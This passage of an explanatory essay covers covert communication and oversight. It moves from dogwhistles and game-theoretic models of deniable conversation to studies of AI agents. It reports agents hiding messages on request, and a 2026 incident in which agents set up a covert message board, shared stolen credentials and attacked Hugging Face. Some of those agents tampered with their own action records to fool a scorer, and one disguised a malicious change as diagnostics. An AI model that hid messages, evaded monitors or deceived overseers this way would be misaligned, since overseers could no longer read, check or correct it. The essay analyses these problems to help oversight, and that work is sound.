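McCready and the linguist Robert Henderson explain the importance of wording with a signalling game. A speaker picks words, and each listener uses them to guess the speaker's persona, meaning the kind of person the speaker is. Listeners differ in how likely they thought each persona was beforehand, and in how strongly they associate the words with it. They combine the two by Bayes' rule:

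P(persona | words) ∝ P(persona) × P(words | persona)

The speaker cares about the sum of all listeners' approval. McCready's full formula also includes the speaker's own preference among personas, which the following example leaves out.

Suppose a politician addresses 100 people. Half of them would like an evangelical leader and initially think there is a 50% chance that this politician is one. They know that evangelicals are nine times as likely as other people to say "wonder-working power". The other half are wary of evangelicals and start at 20%. They think evangelicals and other people are equally likely to use the phrase, so hearing it leaves their estimate at 20%. A friendly listener who is certain that the politician is evangelical adds one point of approval, and a wary listener who is certain subtracts one. Less certain listeners add or subtract in proportion to their estimates.

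| What the politician says | Friendly half's estimate | Wary half's estimate | Total approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary phrase | 50% | 20% | 25 − 10 = 15 |
| "Wonder-working power", wary half unaware | 90% | 20% | 45 − 10 = 35 |
| "Wonder-working power", wary half aware | 90% | 69% | 45 − 35 = 10 |
| "I am an evangelical" | 100% | 100% | 50 − 50 = 0 |

The dogwhistle is best as long as the wary half don't know the association. Once they do, the politician would be better off with an ordinary phrase.

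In this example the phrase conveys only what kind of person is speaking. McCready calls this an identifying dogwhistle. Jill Stein, the Green Party's presidential candidate in 2016, used another when she referred to "big pharma". The phrase just means large drug companies, but many people associated it with opponents of vaccines and took her for one.

An enriching dogwhistle also changes what the sentence means. Ryan's "inner cities" meant a part of town to everyone and Black neighbourhoods to some. In Henderson and McCready's account, listeners can recover the richer meaning only if they have first recognised the persona. The two kinds aren't always easy to tell apart. Saul thinks some evangelicals may have heard Bush's line as a statement about the power of Christ. But when she presented the example to American audiences, some Christians told her that this reading would be heretical. Listeners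 who rejected that reading could still have heard the line as a sign that Bush was one of them.

### How a code loses its cover

Wary listeners can watch for hidden messages, but they rarely all learn a code at once. In the example, each wary listener who learns the association lowers the politician's total by about half a point. The coded phrase still works better for the politician than an ordinary one until about 81% of the wary half know the association. If disapproval counts twice as much as approval, that figure falls to 41%. A code can therefore stay in use long after some of its opponents have learned to read it, especially if they can't do much harm to its users.

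A coded meaning also becomes harder to deny when innocent speakers stop using the phrase. Suppose people use a phrase 1,000 times a month, and 10 of those uses are coded. Any given use has a 1% chance of being coded. If the code becomes notorious and innocent speakers drop 900 of their 990 uses, that chance rises to 10%, even though nobody has sent more coded messages. Anyone who still uses the phrase then looks more suspicious.

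Some codes stay deniable because innocent people have no reason to stop using the same symbols. White supremacists use "88" for "Heil Hitler", since H is the eighth letter of the alphabet. Oxford University Press (2024) notes in a blog post that an 88 on a stranger's sweatshirt might also be the year they graduated. The code remains deniable even though opponents have long known it.

An implicit dogwhistle can also fail if its targets notice it. Dukakis had a large lead before the Horton advert, and his support fell as it aired. Late in the campaign Jesse Jackson, the civil rights leader, called the advert racist. Many people dismissed the charge, but it was widely discussed, and Dukakis began to recover in the polls.

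Polls change for many reasons, so Saul puts more weight on survey data from the campaign, which the political scientist Tali Mendelberg analysed. The more voters had seen of the advert, the more strongly racial resentment was associated with support for Bush's father, George H. W. Bush, and this link began to weaken after Jackson spoke. In Mendelberg's experiments, resentment was related to people's policy preferences after they watched an advert with an implicit racial message, but not after one with an explicit message. The experiments are stronger evidence because other campaign events could not have affected their results.

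Exposure therefore affects the two kinds of dogwhistle differently. Evangelicals could still read Bush's phrase after a journalist had explained it to everyone else, whereas the Horton advert, once exposed, lost much of its power over the people it was meant to influence. A sender whose partner knowingly reads a code is in the same position as Bush. Exposure stops the code from hiding their messages, but the partner can still read it until the two agree on a new one.

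Exposing a code in public also lets people act against it together, which private vigilance can't do. A thousand listeners may each suspect a remark without knowing whether anyone else does, but an open accusation like Jackson's makes the suspicion common knowledge. The accuser may be criticized for it, though. Critics called Jackson's charge an attempt to "play the race card". Berstler suggests that polite American society may apply a two-tracking norm to bigoted hints, which would help explain why people who object to them are sometimes condemned as crass or aggressive.

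### Lists of known codes

An obvious way to detect dogwhistles automatically is to check messages against a list of known ones. In 2023 Mendelsohn and colleagues published a glossary of 340 dogwhistles and used it to test GPT-3, an early large language model, which recognised some types much better than others. In 2024 Kruk and colleagues used language models to separate the coded uses of such terms from the ordinary ones. A list alone can't do that, because it would flag "88" as a neo-Nazi code even when someone is giving their graduation year.

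Newer models can recognise more of the published codes and make better use of context. But somebody has to notice a code before it can go into a glossary, and people usually notice one because different speakers keep using it in similar ways. Quaranto treats this recurrence as a defining feature of covertly coded speech. A new code has no such history, and by the time it does, the senders may have moved on to another, as they do in Dunivin and Smaldino's model.

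Political dogwhistles are also unusually easy to document. They have to reach thousands of strangers, so the association between the words and the message must be public, and researchers can find it. But the two sellers in the simulated market only need each other to understand their first-letter code. Unless their agreement leaks, no glossary will list the code and no language model will have been trained on it. The overseer's model will therefore interpret "Supply looks steady this hour" as a remark about supply, however much it has learned about coded language.

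## Conversations an observer can read in full and still not object to

The sellers' first-letter code stops hiding anything once the overseer learns it. *Subversive Conversations* (Antic, Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2025) studies two people who use no code. The overseer, called the observer in the paper, sees everything the two say and understands it exactly as they do. He can object if he thinks their decision went against his interests. In many situations, the two can still reach every decision they would have reached in private without ever giving him grounds to object.

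### Nine possible mines

Two managers have to decide whether to open a mine. One knows its economic benefit and the other knows its environmental harm. Each of these can be 0, 1/2 or 1, and all nine combinations are equally likely. A mine is good if the benefit exceeds the harm, mediocre if the two are equal, and bad if the harm is greater.

| | Cost 0 | Cost 1/2 | Cost 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit 0 | Mediocre | Bad | Bad |
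| Benefit 1/2 | Good | Mediocre | Bad |
| Benefit 1 | Good | Good | Mediocre |

Both managers want to open a mine if it is good or mediocre. The public, which is the overseer here, cares more about the environment and dislikes a mediocre mine as much as a bad one. The public will accept a mine only if it has at least an even chance of being good.

If the managers could talk in private and announce only their decision, they would open the mine in six of the nine cases, three good and three mediocre. The public would then put the chance of a good mine at 50% and let it go ahead. But the public hears everything the managers say while they work out which case they are in. Suppose the benefit manager simply states the benefit and the cost manager then decides. If the benefit is 0, they would open the mine only if the cost was also 0, so everyone would know that the mine was mediocre, and the public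 would object.

Antic and colleagues describe a conversation that avoids this. The benefit manager speaks first and, if the benefit is 1/2, says so. The cost manager then rejects the mine if the cost is 1. Otherwise she accepts, saying only that the cost is not high.

If the benefit is 0 or 1, the benefit manager says "You decide", which doesn't reveal whether it is 0 or 1. The cost manager accepts the mine if the cost is 0. If the cost is 1/2 or 1, she asks "What do you think?" The benefit manager then rejects the mine if the benefit is 0, because it is bad at either cost, and accepts it if the benefit is 1, because it is at least mediocre.

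| What the public hears | What the mine could be | Chance that it is good |
|---|---|---|
| "Medium benefit." "Cost not high – accept." | Benefit 1/2 with cost 0 (good) or 1/2 (mediocre) | 50% |
| "Medium benefit." "High cost – reject." | Benefit 1/2 with cost 1 (bad) | 0% |
| "You decide." "Low cost – accept." | Cost 0 with benefit 1 (good) or 0 (mediocre) | 50% |
| "You decide." "What do you think?" "High benefit – accept." | Benefit 1 with cost 1/2 (good) or 1 (mediocre) | 50% |
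| "You decide." "What do you think?" "Low benefit – reject." | Benefit 0 with cost 1/2 or 1 (both bad) | 0% |

The five endings cover all nine cases. The managers open every mine they want, and whenever they do, the public faces exactly even odds. Unlike an officer who hears a veiled bribe and is unsure what the driver meant, the public knows what the managers meant. It is unsure only of one fact, such as whether the cost was 0 or 1/2, and only one of the managers ever knows the answer. Neither manager has a reason to depart from the script, because it already gives both of them the decision they want.

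The public may have no grounds to object, but it gains nothing either. If a good mine is worth 1 to the public and a mediocre one is worth −1, the mines the managers open are worth zero to it on average. The public would do equally well by banning all mines, and better if it could see each mine's benefit and cost and allow only the good ones.

The managers' success also depends on Antic and colleagues' assumption that the public lets a mine through when it is exactly indifferent, as it is at even odds. If the public insisted on a 60% chance of a good mine, no conversation could get all six mines through, since even announcing only the decision gives just a 50% chance. The managers might then have to give up some mediocre mines to keep the good ones.

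### Why good news has to wait

Antic and colleagues sort the possible cases into three zones. In the agreement zone, everyone wants to accept. In the rejection zone, everyone wants to reject. In the conflict zone, the managers want to accept but the overseer does not. Slack is the probability of agreement minus the probability of conflict. For the mine, each zone contains three of the nine cases, so slack is 3/9 − 3/9 = 0.

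If slack is negative at the start, the overseer will object to a bare decision to accept, and no conversation can help. If slack is zero or more, a single manager who knew both the benefit and the cost could just announce her decision. Two managers who each know only one of these have a harder task, because they must keep slack from going negative after every statement. Slack at any point in the conversation is the average of the slack at the endings still possible, weighted by their probabilities. If it is negative, at least one of those endings has negative slack, and the overseer will object if the managers reach it.

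This is why the benefit manager can't start with her best news. Suppose she announces a benefit of 1 whenever that is true. The managers would then open the mine at any cost, and two of the three possible mines are good, which is more than the public requires. But when she doesn't announce this, the public knows that the benefit is 0 or 1/2. The managers want to open three of the remaining mines, and only one of them is good. Her announcement has separated these three from the good mines that were needed to offset the bad ones.

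### Choosing between two candidates

The same approach works when information is much more detailed. Suppose a panel of two must hire one of two candidates, and each panellist has scored a different candidate from 0 to 100. The two scores are independent, and all values are equally likely. The overseer wants the better candidate. Both panellists favour the first candidate and would reject him only if the second scored more than 20 points higher.

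Antic and colleagues describe a conversation that takes at most four turns. The first panellist names two scores equally far from 50, such as "30 or 70", one of which is her candidate's. If the second candidate's score lies between them, the second panellist states it and the first decides. If it lies outside that range, the second panellist passes, the first states her candidate's exact score, and the second decides.

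Say the second candidate scored 45. The panel hires the first candidate whether he scored 30 or 70, since 30 is within 20 points of 45. The overseer considers the two scores equally likely, so to him there is an even chance that the panel hired the better person. Now say the second panellist passes and the first reveals that her candidate scored 70. The panel will hire her candidate if the other scored below 30, which makes hers the better one, or between 70 and 90, which makes hers the worse one. The first range is 30 points wide and the second is 20, so the chance that the panel chose correctly is 60%.

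The panel can follow this script whatever the size of its bias, and an unbiased panel could follow it too, so an observer can't tell from the transcript whether the panel is biased. Antic and colleagues conclude that documenting and auditing a committee's discussions may not be enough to eliminate biased hiring.

An overseer with records of many decisions could detect a biased panel. If the panel's favourites are on average no better than their rivals, an unbiased panel would hire them 50% of the time, and one with a 20-point bias would hire them 68% of the time. The records still wouldn't show which particular hires were wrong.

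Antic and colleagues prove mathematically that such conversations exist, but do not test whether real committees find them. The participants have to agree on the script and follow it without revealing too much too soon. The overseer also has to stay passive, without interrupting, limiting the conversation's length or choosing its format. If the public could inspect the environmental survey, it would learn the mine's cost. Questioning the managers would not be enough, since a manager could lie about the cost. In two of the three endings where the managers accept, knowing the cost would show whether the mine was good or mediocre. In the third, the public already knows that the cost is 0 and would have to check the benefit instead.

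### Dead ends

Some problems have no solution even when slack starts at zero or more. In the simplest example, each of two managers has a signal that is either good or bad. The managers want to go ahead if at least one signal is good, while the overseer wants them to go ahead only if both are. If each signal independently has a 2/3 chance of being good, then both are good with probability 4/9, exactly one with probability 4/9, and neither with probability 1/9, so slack is zero.

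A manager with a good signal already knows that she wants to accept. If she did so at once, the overseer wouldn't object, because the other signal is probably good as well. But if she does this half the time when her signal is good, she uses up 2/9 of agreement and only 1/9 of conflict. That leaves 2/9 of agreement against 3/9 of conflict, so slack is negative and the managers will fail somewhere else. She can safely make only remarks that keep slack at exactly zero, and each of these leaves the other manager facing a copy of the original problem. They could talk forever without reaching a decision, which Antic and colleagues call a dead end.

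Extra slack doesn't solve the problem in this case either. Suppose each signal has a 90% chance of being good, so that both are good with probability 81% and they conflict with probability only 18%. The managers can now make some decisions safely, but not all. Before they reject a project, they have to establish that both signals are bad, and because they speak in turn, one bad signal comes out first. The second may still be good, and if it is, the managers want to accept a project that everyone knows has failed the overseer's test.

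The order of speaking can also matter. Suppose the managers still need only one good signal, but the overseer cares only about the first manager's. If the first signal is good at least half the time, the second manager can announce her signal and let the first manager decide. When the second signal is good, they accept whatever the first one is, and the overseer has at least even odds that the first is good. When the second is bad, they accept only if the first is good, which is what the overseer wants. But if the first signal is good a third of the time and the second is good half the time, slack is zero and no conversation works.

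In another case that doesn't work, the managers want to accept when their signals match, but the overseer wants them to accept only when both signals are good. The manager who decides has to know the other's signal, so the other must have stated it publicly. If she said hers was bad and her colleague then accepts, the overseer knows that both signals are bad.

When there are finitely many possible signals, every dead end breaks down into versions of these three. But an overseer who insists on two separate tests is not always safe. Suppose benefit and cost can take any value from 0 to 1, the managers want every project whose benefit exceeds its cost, and the overseer requires an above-average benefit and a below-average cost. Slack is zero there too, but Antic and colleagues construct a conversation that works. With finer information, the managers have more ways to group good cases with mediocre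 ones.

### A secret tip and a public coin

For their main results on conversations, Antic and colleagues assume that the two managers' information is independent, because related signals could help the managers interpret each other's remarks in ways that the overseer can't, which would amount to encryption. In *Secret Communication with Plausible Deniability*, Cheng, Kim and Tam (2026) study a hidden relation of this kind. A sender knows some truth and wants to pass it to a partner. Everyone can see a public signal, the sender's message and what the partner does next, but only the sender and the partner know how the message is related to the signal.

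Suppose a company's next results will be good or bad, and the partner owns shares in it. Someone tosses a coin in public, and the sender then posts one of two bland remarks. The sender uses one remark if the coin and the results match (heads with good, or tails with bad) and the other if they don't. Each remark is equally likely whatever the results are, so the remark alone reveals nothing about them, and neither does the coin. But the partner, who knows the rule, can combine the two and learn the results with certainty.

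Cavounidis, Furlan and Georgiadis-Harris (2025), in *Perfect Secrecy in the Wild*, work out when this kind of complete revelation is possible. In their version, the eavesdropper knows the rule but can't see the coin. For each way the coin can land, they add up its probability under every possible truth, and the total must be no more than 1. With two possible truths, the total for heads is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, which is within the limit. With three it is 3/2, so the partner can't learn the truth every time while the eavesdropper learns nothing. A fair die would work for up to six truths. The one-time pad, a cipher that uses a fresh random key for each message, is a special case. Claude Shannon proved that it is perfectly secret if there are at least as many possible keys as messages.

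The tip about the company's results is therefore perfectly secret, but the partner can hardly use it. If she sells all her shares, the overseer will wonder why, because he knows that she would have kept them if she had heard no news and that a coin toss gives her no reason to sell.

Cheng and colleagues say that communication is plausibly deniable if the public signal alone could justify anything the partner does in response to it. The overseer doesn't know the partner's exact preferences, such as how cautious she is, but he does know her default action, which is what she does without any news, and that better prospects make her want to buy more. An action is deniable if it would be the best response to the public signal for someone who fits that description. When the signal is a coin toss, only the default action passes this test, so although the tip can reveal everything, any other action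 shows that she knew something.

### Which tips are safe to act on

A more informative public signal gives the partner some cover. Cheng and colleagues give a numerical example with three possible truths and three public signals. The truths might be a company's prospects, and the signals might be the tone of a report about it. The table gives the probability of each report.

| Prospects | Gloomy report | Mixed report | Upbeat report |
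|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Middling | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Good | 10% | 20% | 70% |

As prospects improve, the gloomy report becomes steadily less likely and the upbeat one steadily more likely. Cheng and colleagues call such signals directional. After a gloomy report, an investor who would otherwise have held her shares might reasonably keep or sell them, but she has no reason to buy more. After an upbeat report, she might hold or buy.

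The mixed report is most likely when prospects are middling, so it can justify either buying or selling. An investor who mainly feared bad prospects might be reassured and buy, while one who hoped for good prospects might be disappointed and sell. The overseer doesn't know which kind of investor the partner is, so he can't rule out either explanation for the partner's trade.

This limits what the sender can safely tell her. If a tip after a gloomy report revealed that prospects were middling, some investors would be relieved enough to buy, and the report would not explain their purchases. So after a gloomy report, the partner can learn at most that the truth lies below some cutoff, which rules out the best prospects but never the worst. After an upbeat report, she can learn at most that the truth lies above some cutoff.

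Cheng and colleagues also find the most informative communication that is both secret and deniable in this example. It would tell the partner the following:

| Prospects | After a gloomy report | After a mixed report | After an upbeat report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | "Bad" 1/2 of the time, "not good" 1/3, nothing new 1/6 | "Bad" | Nothing new |
| Middling | "Not good" 2/3 of the time, nothing new 1/3 | "Middling" | "Not bad" 1/2 of the time, nothing new 1/2 |
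| Good | Nothing new | "Good" | "Good" 3/7 of the time, "not bad" 2/7, nothing new 2/7 |

The partner learns nothing when a report is badly wrong. If prospects are good and the report is gloomy, she would probably profit most from a tip to buy, but nobody could explain the purchase. The most ambiguous report gives her the best cover, and she learns the exact truth whenever it appears. In other examples she might not learn the exact truth, because secrecy may prevent the sender from revealing everything even when any action would be deniable. Cheng and colleagues have no general method for finding the best arrangement when several of the public signals have no direction.

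The result also depends on the overseer not knowing exactly how cautious the partner is. If he knew, he could work out what she should do after each report and would notice many more departures from it. An overseer who can study a partner's past decisions may therefore catch tips that are deniable in this model.

### Martha Stewart's shares

Cheng and colleagues illustrate the problem with the case of Martha Stewart, the American businesswoman and television presenter. She sold all her shares in the drug company ImClone on 27 December 2001, shortly before bad news about the company became public. The US financial regulator, the SEC (2003), alleged that she had acted on an illegal tip from her stockbroker, Peter Bacanovic, and that the two had then created an alibi.

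Stewart said she had already agreed to sell if the price fell below $60. Cheng and colleagues point out that this is the kind of justification their model requires. The share price was public, a falling price is a reason to sell, and her explanation didn't involve a tip. Buying more shares would have been much harder to explain this way.

The SEC alleged that there had been no such agreement, but did not dispute that one would have explained the sale. In August 2006, the SEC (2006) announced a settlement in which Stewart agreed to pay about $195,000 and not to serve as a director of a public company for five years.

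In the model, an action is deniable if some suitable preference could explain it. A real investigator can also ask whether the person had that preference and look for evidence of when she formed her plan. The case also illustrates only half of the model, because the alleged tip was a private communication from a broker and there was no innocent-looking public message for investigators to decipher.

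Deniable action can also protect people who have done nothing wrong. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a compliance officer might want to act on an employee's report of misconduct without exposing the employee to retaliation. The officer would already need to have enough other evidence for the intervention to make sense without the report.

### Shared interests or a shared secret

The managers can succeed only if the overseer shares some of their interests. If the public opposed every mine, there would be no good mines to group with the mediocre ones, and the public would object whenever the managers accepted. Cheng and colleagues' sender and partner can succeed even if the overseer wants to stop everything they do, as long as he doesn't know how the message is related to the public signal.

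The managers could publish their script in advance and lose nothing, since the public already understands every line. But if someone leaked how the other pair's bland remarks relate to the coin, the overseer could read every tip as easily as the partner does.

He might also work it out himself by comparing the company's results, once they become public, with his records of the coin tosses and remarks. If the remarks were unrelated to the results, the chance that ten in a row would fit either the rule or its exact reverse is 2/1,024, or about 0.2%. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that repeated use of the same relation could reveal it, although the sender and partner might agree in advance to change it each time. If they use it only once, the overseer has no pattern to find and can only judge whether the partner's action makes sense without the tip.

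## What AI agents have been seen to do

Researchers have tested whether language models can hide messages on request. In two episodes in 2026, they also saw what agents wrote to each other when nobody had asked them to hide anything. Four different things are easily lumped together as secret communication, and an overseer needs a different remedy for each.

| | What happens | What the overseer needs |
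|---|---|---|
| Unwatched channel | Agents write in a place that nobody is reading | To find the place and read it |
| Shorthand | Agents compress what they write to save space or effort | Context, and practice in reading it |
| Private convention | Some listeners know a meaning that others don't | Evidence from outside the message, such as what listeners do |
| Deliberate hiding | An agent chooses its words or its channel so that the overseer won't notice or understand | Evidence of the agent's purpose, and a way to stop it |

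One episode can involve several of these. For example, the two sellers who give meanings to first letters use a private convention to hide their instructions. Private conventions are not always used to hide something, as when a family has a pet name for its car.

### Hiding on request

In the usual test, one model is given a secret and an ordinary task, such as writing travel advice, and a second model tries to recover the secret from the resulting text. If it can't, the first model may have failed to hide the secret in the text, or the second may have failed to find it. *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (Tailor, Pan and colleagues, 2026) separates these failures by adding a program that is given the secret and checks whether the text contains it.

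In one test, three small models (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash) each wrote 400 texts under each of six rules for encoding a secret, 7,200 texts in all. Each model then acted as the partner and tried to read the secrets in its own texts. The sender and partner both knew the rule. In 168 texts, a program could reconstruct a secret that the partner had missed.

Another 706 texts, almost a tenth of the total, carried the secret in patterns that the rule had not specified. Gemini wrote 675 of them, more than a quarter of its output, while Claude wrote 23 and GPT wrote 8. This is unlikely to be coincidence, because the same checks found nothing in 1,500 texts paired with unrelated secrets. Under one rule, Gemini recovered the secret from 331 of its own 400 texts, although the original checking program had not found the expected code in any of them.

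The instructions covered how to turn the secret into symbols but didn't always specify where in the text to put them, so the model had to choose, which need not imply cunning. Tailor and colleagues also caution that being able to reconstruct a message doesn't prove the model meant to encode it that way. Even so, an auditor who knew the rule but looked only for its most obvious form would have missed hundreds of messages.

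The models differed just as much when reading the messages. All three received the same 158 texts that used one of these patterns. Gemini recovered 157 of the secrets, GPT 19 and Claude one. On a sample of 72 texts, Claude's score rose from 5 to 57 when the researchers explained how to find the symbols, and GPT's rose from 16 to 30. Claude's main difficulty, then, was knowing where to look, even though it had been told the rule. An overseer who uses one company's model to check another's writing could have the same trouble.

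Gemini's high score as a reader overstates how accurately it decodes hidden messages. The researchers edited 58 texts so that one letter of the hidden message changed. Gemini returned the original message 44 times and the new one only four times. When they replaced the whole message, it returned the new one in 48 of 49 cases. It was probably reading part of the code and guessing the rest, which would work poorly for a message that is hard to guess, such as a password.

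Some failures had more mundane causes. One rule required a minimum number of sentences, and 337 of GPT's 400 texts were too short. GPT followed that rule completely in 17 texts, Claude in 262, and Gemini in 338.

These results measure how well models can hide a message when told to, so an overseer can't use them to estimate how often a model would choose to. They also don't show whether a person would find the travel advice odd. Larger models may well be better at both hiding and reading messages. Agents don't always need someone to supply the code. In *Despite Instructions*, Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026) found that some, but not all, pairs of agents develop private conventions through repeated interaction.

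### The message board of July 2026

The agents that found each other on OpenAI's unsanctioned message board were taking a test of hacking skill. Each had to break into a piece of software through a specific flaw. The test's designers estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible. According to METR, the agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. They noticed that they shared a store of software packages with other agents and could leave messages in it.

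An agent started the board by asking for ideas after it had concluded that its task could not be done. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Of the roughly 1,200 agents that eventually took part, about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of them hoped to learn how the test was scored.

OpenAI had meant to keep these agents apart, and many of them recognised that the attack was outside their task. Their behaviour also has an innocent side, since workers who are stuck ask colleagues for help, and one OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases.

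The board was a covert channel, because agents were passing information through a store meant for software. One agent called it "a covert mailbox among agents" in its reasoning. But the messages were mostly in abbreviated English. METR identified about 63,000 of them, not counting files. The first ended "NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA". The agent wanted ideas because no other part of the program used, or "consumed", the output of the flaw it was supposed to exploit.

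An investigator who knows the task can follow a message like that, but METR found many messages difficult to interpret without the context and never worked out what one agent meant by "binding the forge". Other agents often seemed to understand such messages at once. METR suggests that they already shared the context, as copies of the same or similar models working on the same or similar tasks. An equally able outsider could therefore be at a disadvantage even though the agents had not agreed to exclude it.

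Some features of the board looked more secretive than they were. Every message began with "zz". METR believes the agents adopted this prefix to keep messages at the top, because their usual tool listed entries in reverse alphabetical order. On July 13, after one agent accidentally posted under another's name, agents began adding digital signatures, and nineteen of them sent 429 signed messages that day. These signatures prove who wrote a message without hiding its contents.

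Most of the raw traffic would have looked like gibberish to a casual reader. Nearly 90% of the 1.2 million entries were fragments of files, which agents had encoded and split up because each entry had a character limit. METR identified 5,855 files and reassembled 4,489, most of them ordinary compressed archives, though the investigators inspected far fewer.

Twenty-eight of the reassembled files were in a format produced by OpenSSL, a common encryption program. METR lists them without explaining what they were for. The agents may have wanted to keep the contents from OpenAI, or only to protect passwords, as a careful programmer would. Either way, the encryption hid the files' contents but not their existence.

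The board was mainly an unwatched channel full of shorthand. Its users openly shared stolen credentials and discussed how to cheat, and an overseer who read even a small sample would have had good reason to intervene. OpenAI had already had a warning on July 4, when heavy traffic from agents caused an outage in the store, which agents were already using to exchange messages. OpenAI investigated and switched to a fresh copy on July 6, which erased those messages, but the new board was running two days later.

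Reading everything would have been expensive. METR's team used about $400,000 worth of AI credits in six days and left most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. These agents made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about.

### What the agents tried to hide

Some agents on the board deliberately hid things. At least 20% of those METR examined expressed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% managed it in small tests. In the cases METR saw, they always said they wanted to fool the automatic scorer, which they wrongly believed would check how they had found their answers. They also often reasoned about how to get past automated security checks.

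METR found only rare and weak examples of agents reasoning about evading people, but warns that its scans could have missed stronger ones. The clearest attempts at evasion used plain English. One agent submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project and described it as temporary diagnostics. A reader has to inspect the change itself to discover that the description is false.

The AI reviewer that summarised this incident for METR did not make clear that the agent had been deceptive. METR asked a second AI reviewer, which replied that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the board had approved the change. An overseer who relies on AI reviewers can evidently miss deception even when the text is fully legible.

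An agent's failure to alert a human is weaker evidence that it is hiding something. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task, or saw no easy way to do it.

### Slang in the simulated towns

In September 2026, headlines such as Euronews' *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026) reported a finding from Emergence World, a simulation in which agents live together in virtual towns. The experiment followed eight small populations over days and weeks. Emergence AI's *Emergence World* describes an earlier round in which agents had to earn energy to survive and could do anything from chatting to committing arson.

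One of the agents' phrases was "the ledger remembers", a warning that the town recorded what everyone did and that past actions would count against them. Agents used it more than 5,000 times, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026), which draws on Robert Booth's *Guardian* report of 15 September. Baronchelli (2026) points out in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* that nobody had told the agents to invent expressions or rewarded them for it.

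Many of these expressions are conventions, since a newcomer can't guess their local meaning from the words alone. In one town, "cold hands" meant independent reviewers. *AI agents are developing odd dialects humans struggle to follow* (Downes, 2026) quotes an agent on "a paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time". If the term has the same meaning here, the agent was describing a paper that improved after each of three independent reviews.

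An overseer with the transcripts can learn such a term from its earlier uses, as a new employee learns office jargon, so "secret language" is a poor description. Learning the terms may still take a lot of work. Fernández de Lis (2026), in *En un experimento, agentes de IA inventaron su propio idioma*, reports that up to half of the messages in some worlds were indecipherable. Tony Thorne, who runs an archive of slang at King's College London, compared the transcripts to *Finnegans Wake*. Satya Nitta, Emergence's executive chair, concluded that people can observe agents without understanding them. Whatever the agents intended, an overseer who can't read half the messages will have trouble deciding within minutes whether to intervene.

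According to the headline of Fernández de Lis's article, the agents' motive was to shut humans out. The article also mentions episodes of deliberate deception in the experiment. But slang and deception can occur independently, so their appearance in the same towns is not evidence that the agents used slang to deceive anyone.

### Why agents coin words

Agents have ordinary reasons to invent vocabulary. *AI agents in the wild spontaneously develop shared vocabularies* (Price et al., 2026) traces new names through 2.56 million messages from eight simulated towns, 40 grid worlds and a public social network. Agents coined many names, but few caught on. They were more likely to adopt a name they had been exposed to, and in the towns and on the social network they favoured shorter ones. The names that spread across a town within hours mostly referred to tools and proposals, which anyone working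 in a group needs to mention often.

After agents in one of the towns tried to write outside their simulation, they coined a burst of new names. Perhaps they only needed words for a new project, but an overseer would want to know about that project. A sudden increase in new names may therefore deserve a closer look even if none of them conceals anything. In follow-up experiments, separate populations settled on different conventions, so a glossary compiled in one town may be of little use in another.

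A group's language can change without its members changing how they write. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (2026) describes online communities of agents whose vocabularies grew more distinct, including one that moved from general technical terms towards regulatory jargon. It attributes this to communities attracting and keeping agents that already write alike. Shared habits may also have contributed to the slang in Emergence's towns, since Downes notes that agents used less of it when different models took part.

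Pressure to be brief can push shorthand much further. In *GlossoGen* (2026), agents handled a simulated emergency in which they had different information and a limited budget for messages. When they could also review afterwards how it had gone, capable models developed new, non-English languages with their own grammatical rules. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026) presents the project, led by Elias Stengel-Eskin and Simon Kirby, as research into how agents communicate and coordinate. The budget gave the agents a reason to compress their messages even if they had no wish to hide them, but the languages still worry the researchers because people can't easily read them.

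New agents could learn these languages, and so could some models too weak to create one. An overseer might therefore be able to train a model to translate them. The overseer would at least see that these messages needed translating, which was not obvious with the seller's remark about steady supply.

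## Reading every message: what a passive audit can certify

No single remark reveals the sellers' first-letter code, but the code may change how often each remark appears. Cryptographers define undetectability by comparing those frequencies with an innocent sender's. This comparison assumes that the overseer already knows what innocent senders write.

### How much of a trace a code leaves

Suppose sellers post only two remarks, "Supply looks steady" and "Lots of stock today", and innocent sellers use each half the time. The colluding pair want to hold their asking price three-quarters of the time, so 75% of their remarks begin with S.

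The cryptographer Christian Cachin proposed measuring this difference by relative entropy. As Hopper and colleagues describe his definition, a system is secure if the relative entropy between innocent messages and messages with hidden content is small. If innocent senders use message m with frequency P(m), and senders with something to hide use it with frequency Q(m), the formula is

D = Σ P(m) × log₂[P(m) / Q(m)]

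For the remark about steady supply, the term is 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.75), or about −0.29. For the other remark, it is 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.25), or 0.50. Their sum, D, is about 0.21 bits. Each logarithm measures how strongly a remark is evidence of innocence, and D is the average over an innocent seller's remarks. If D is zero, the two sets of frequencies are identical and no test on the messages can do better than guessing.

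Evidence from independent remarks adds up, so 20 remarks provide about 4.2 bits. An overseer could, for example, flag every seller who begins at least 14 of 20 remarks with S. The table shows how well this rule works against pairs who use the S remark more or less often.

| Share of the pair's remarks that begin with S | Relative entropy per remark | Best possible AUC on one remark | Chance that the 14-in-20 rule flags the seller |
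|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (same as innocent sellers) | 0 | 0.50 | 5.8% |
| 60% | 0.03 bits | 0.55 | 25% |
| 75% | 0.21 bits | 0.625 | 79% |
| 90% | 0.74 bits | 0.70 | 99.8% |

A pair who happened to want each instruction half the time would be in the first row and leave no trace in these counts.

Matching the frequency of each message is not enough. Hopper and colleagues give the example of computers that number the data packets they send. Each packet might look normal on its own, but a warden would become very suspicious if all of a sender's packets had odd numbers. The researchers therefore define the reference distribution over the whole sequence of messages, so that it also covers how each message depends on earlier ones.

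### An overseer with limited computing power

For covert channels that would cost too much to eliminate, a US Department of Defense guide known as the Light Pink Book recommends limiting how much information they can carry and auditing their use. Hopper and colleagues asked whether an auditor could detect that use at all, and they used a game to define success.

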